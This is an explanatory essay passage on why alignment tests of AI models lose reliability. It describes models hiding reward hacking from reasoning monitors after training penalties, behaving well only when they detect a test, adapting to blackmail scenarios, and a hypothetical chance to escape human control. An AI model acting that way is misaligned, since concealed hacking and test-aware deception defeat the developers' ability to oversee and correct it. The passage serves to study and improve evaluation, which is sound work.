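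### How tests wear out

Using a test to choose among models makes its scores less reliable, though less so than training on it does. If twenty models each have a true success rate of 90% on distinguishing inputs and the developer tries each on 100 of them, the best will typically score about 95% by luck. Retesting that model on fresh inputs would correct the error. The problem is more lasting when developers use the scores to decide what to train next, because the candidates then gradually adapt to that particular test. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz limited how often the test scores could be checked for this reason. They also mention a remedy from privacy research, which is to add random noise to each score before the developer sees it.

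Years of tuning on ImageNet hardly affected how models ranked on new images, which is fairly reassuring about reusing tests of ordinary accuracy. Goal tests may become less informative with reuse sooner than accuracy tests do, since they often contain only a few kinds of scenario. A model can learn to handle those scenarios without changing its behaviour elsewhere, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 may have done with the blackmail dilemmas.

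Training a model against one sign of misbehaviour can make that sign less reliable. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses a small training run, not part of any released model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Over the run, words associated with such reward hacking became 61% rarer, while the characteristics of hacked solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer covered the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant.

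If the number of hacks rose by the same 26%, every 100 hacks at the start became 126 by the end, and silent hacks increased from about 11 to 46. A developer who selected the checkpoint with the fewest mentions of hacking would probably have chosen one from the end of the run, when the model hacked most.

Models may also detect that they are being tested. If a model with a wrong goal behaves well whenever it detects a test, it passes as often as an aligned model, and the chance of alignment after a pass in the Bayes calculation falls back to the original 10%. Repeated selection can make this worse because it favours the misaligned candidates that are best at detecting the test.

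A pass rate therefore means little unless the developer knows the test's sensitivity, which is the share of misbehavior it catches. *Calibrating alignment evals* compares a 97% pass rate on a test with 60% sensitivity to the same pass rate on a test with 99% sensitivity. If neither test raises false alarms, the model misbehaved in 5% of cases on the first test and just over 3% on the second. Researchers can estimate sensitivity by building models with a known flaw and counting how often the test finds it. But that estimate applies to planted flaws, which may be easier or harder to find than the ones training produces by accident.

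### Situations nobody can safely test

Every method so far relies on observing some inputs where the intended goal and the proxy lead to different behaviour, or on knowing what such an input would look like. But developers can't safely observe how a model behaves on the most dangerous inputs. In his essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers an AI system that has a real opportunity to escape human control. Developers want to know that it would decline, but they can't test this by offering it the opportunity, because if it accepts, they may not get another try. They have to infer its behaviour on dangerous inputs from training and testing on safe ones, a problem Carlsmith calls "generalization without room for mistakes".

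The difficulty grows as models become more capable. A system that is very good at manipulating people could be dangerous in any long conversation, and one that is very good at hacking could be dangerous on most computer networks, so developers have fewer inputs they can safely test. There are also harmless inputs they can't produce. For instance, they can't yet show a model convincing evidence that somebody has cured cancer, so they can't observe how it would behave if that had happened.

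Carlsmith doesn't think this makes the task hopeless. People are often justifiably confident that a friend wouldn't kill them, even though the friend has never had a good opportunity to, and engineers landed people on the moon without a full rehearsal. A model also only has to behave well on the dangerous inputs it will receive, not on every possible one. Developers can study an AI system far more thoroughly than psychologists can study a person, by running it on an enormous variety of safe inputs and repeating this after each change to its training.

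Developers could also rehearse the change from safe to dangerous inputs with a harmless substitute. For example, they could train models on tasks without a certain kind of temptation, select one by the methods above, and then introduce the temptation where giving in does no damage. If the selected models kept behaving well across many such changes, developers would have some evidence about how a model would handle the change to dangerous inputs, which they can't rehearse. Carlsmith's condition for relying on this evidence is that the model isn't adjusting its behaviour to mislead developers, since such a model could pass every rehearsal and still misbehave when the damage would be real.
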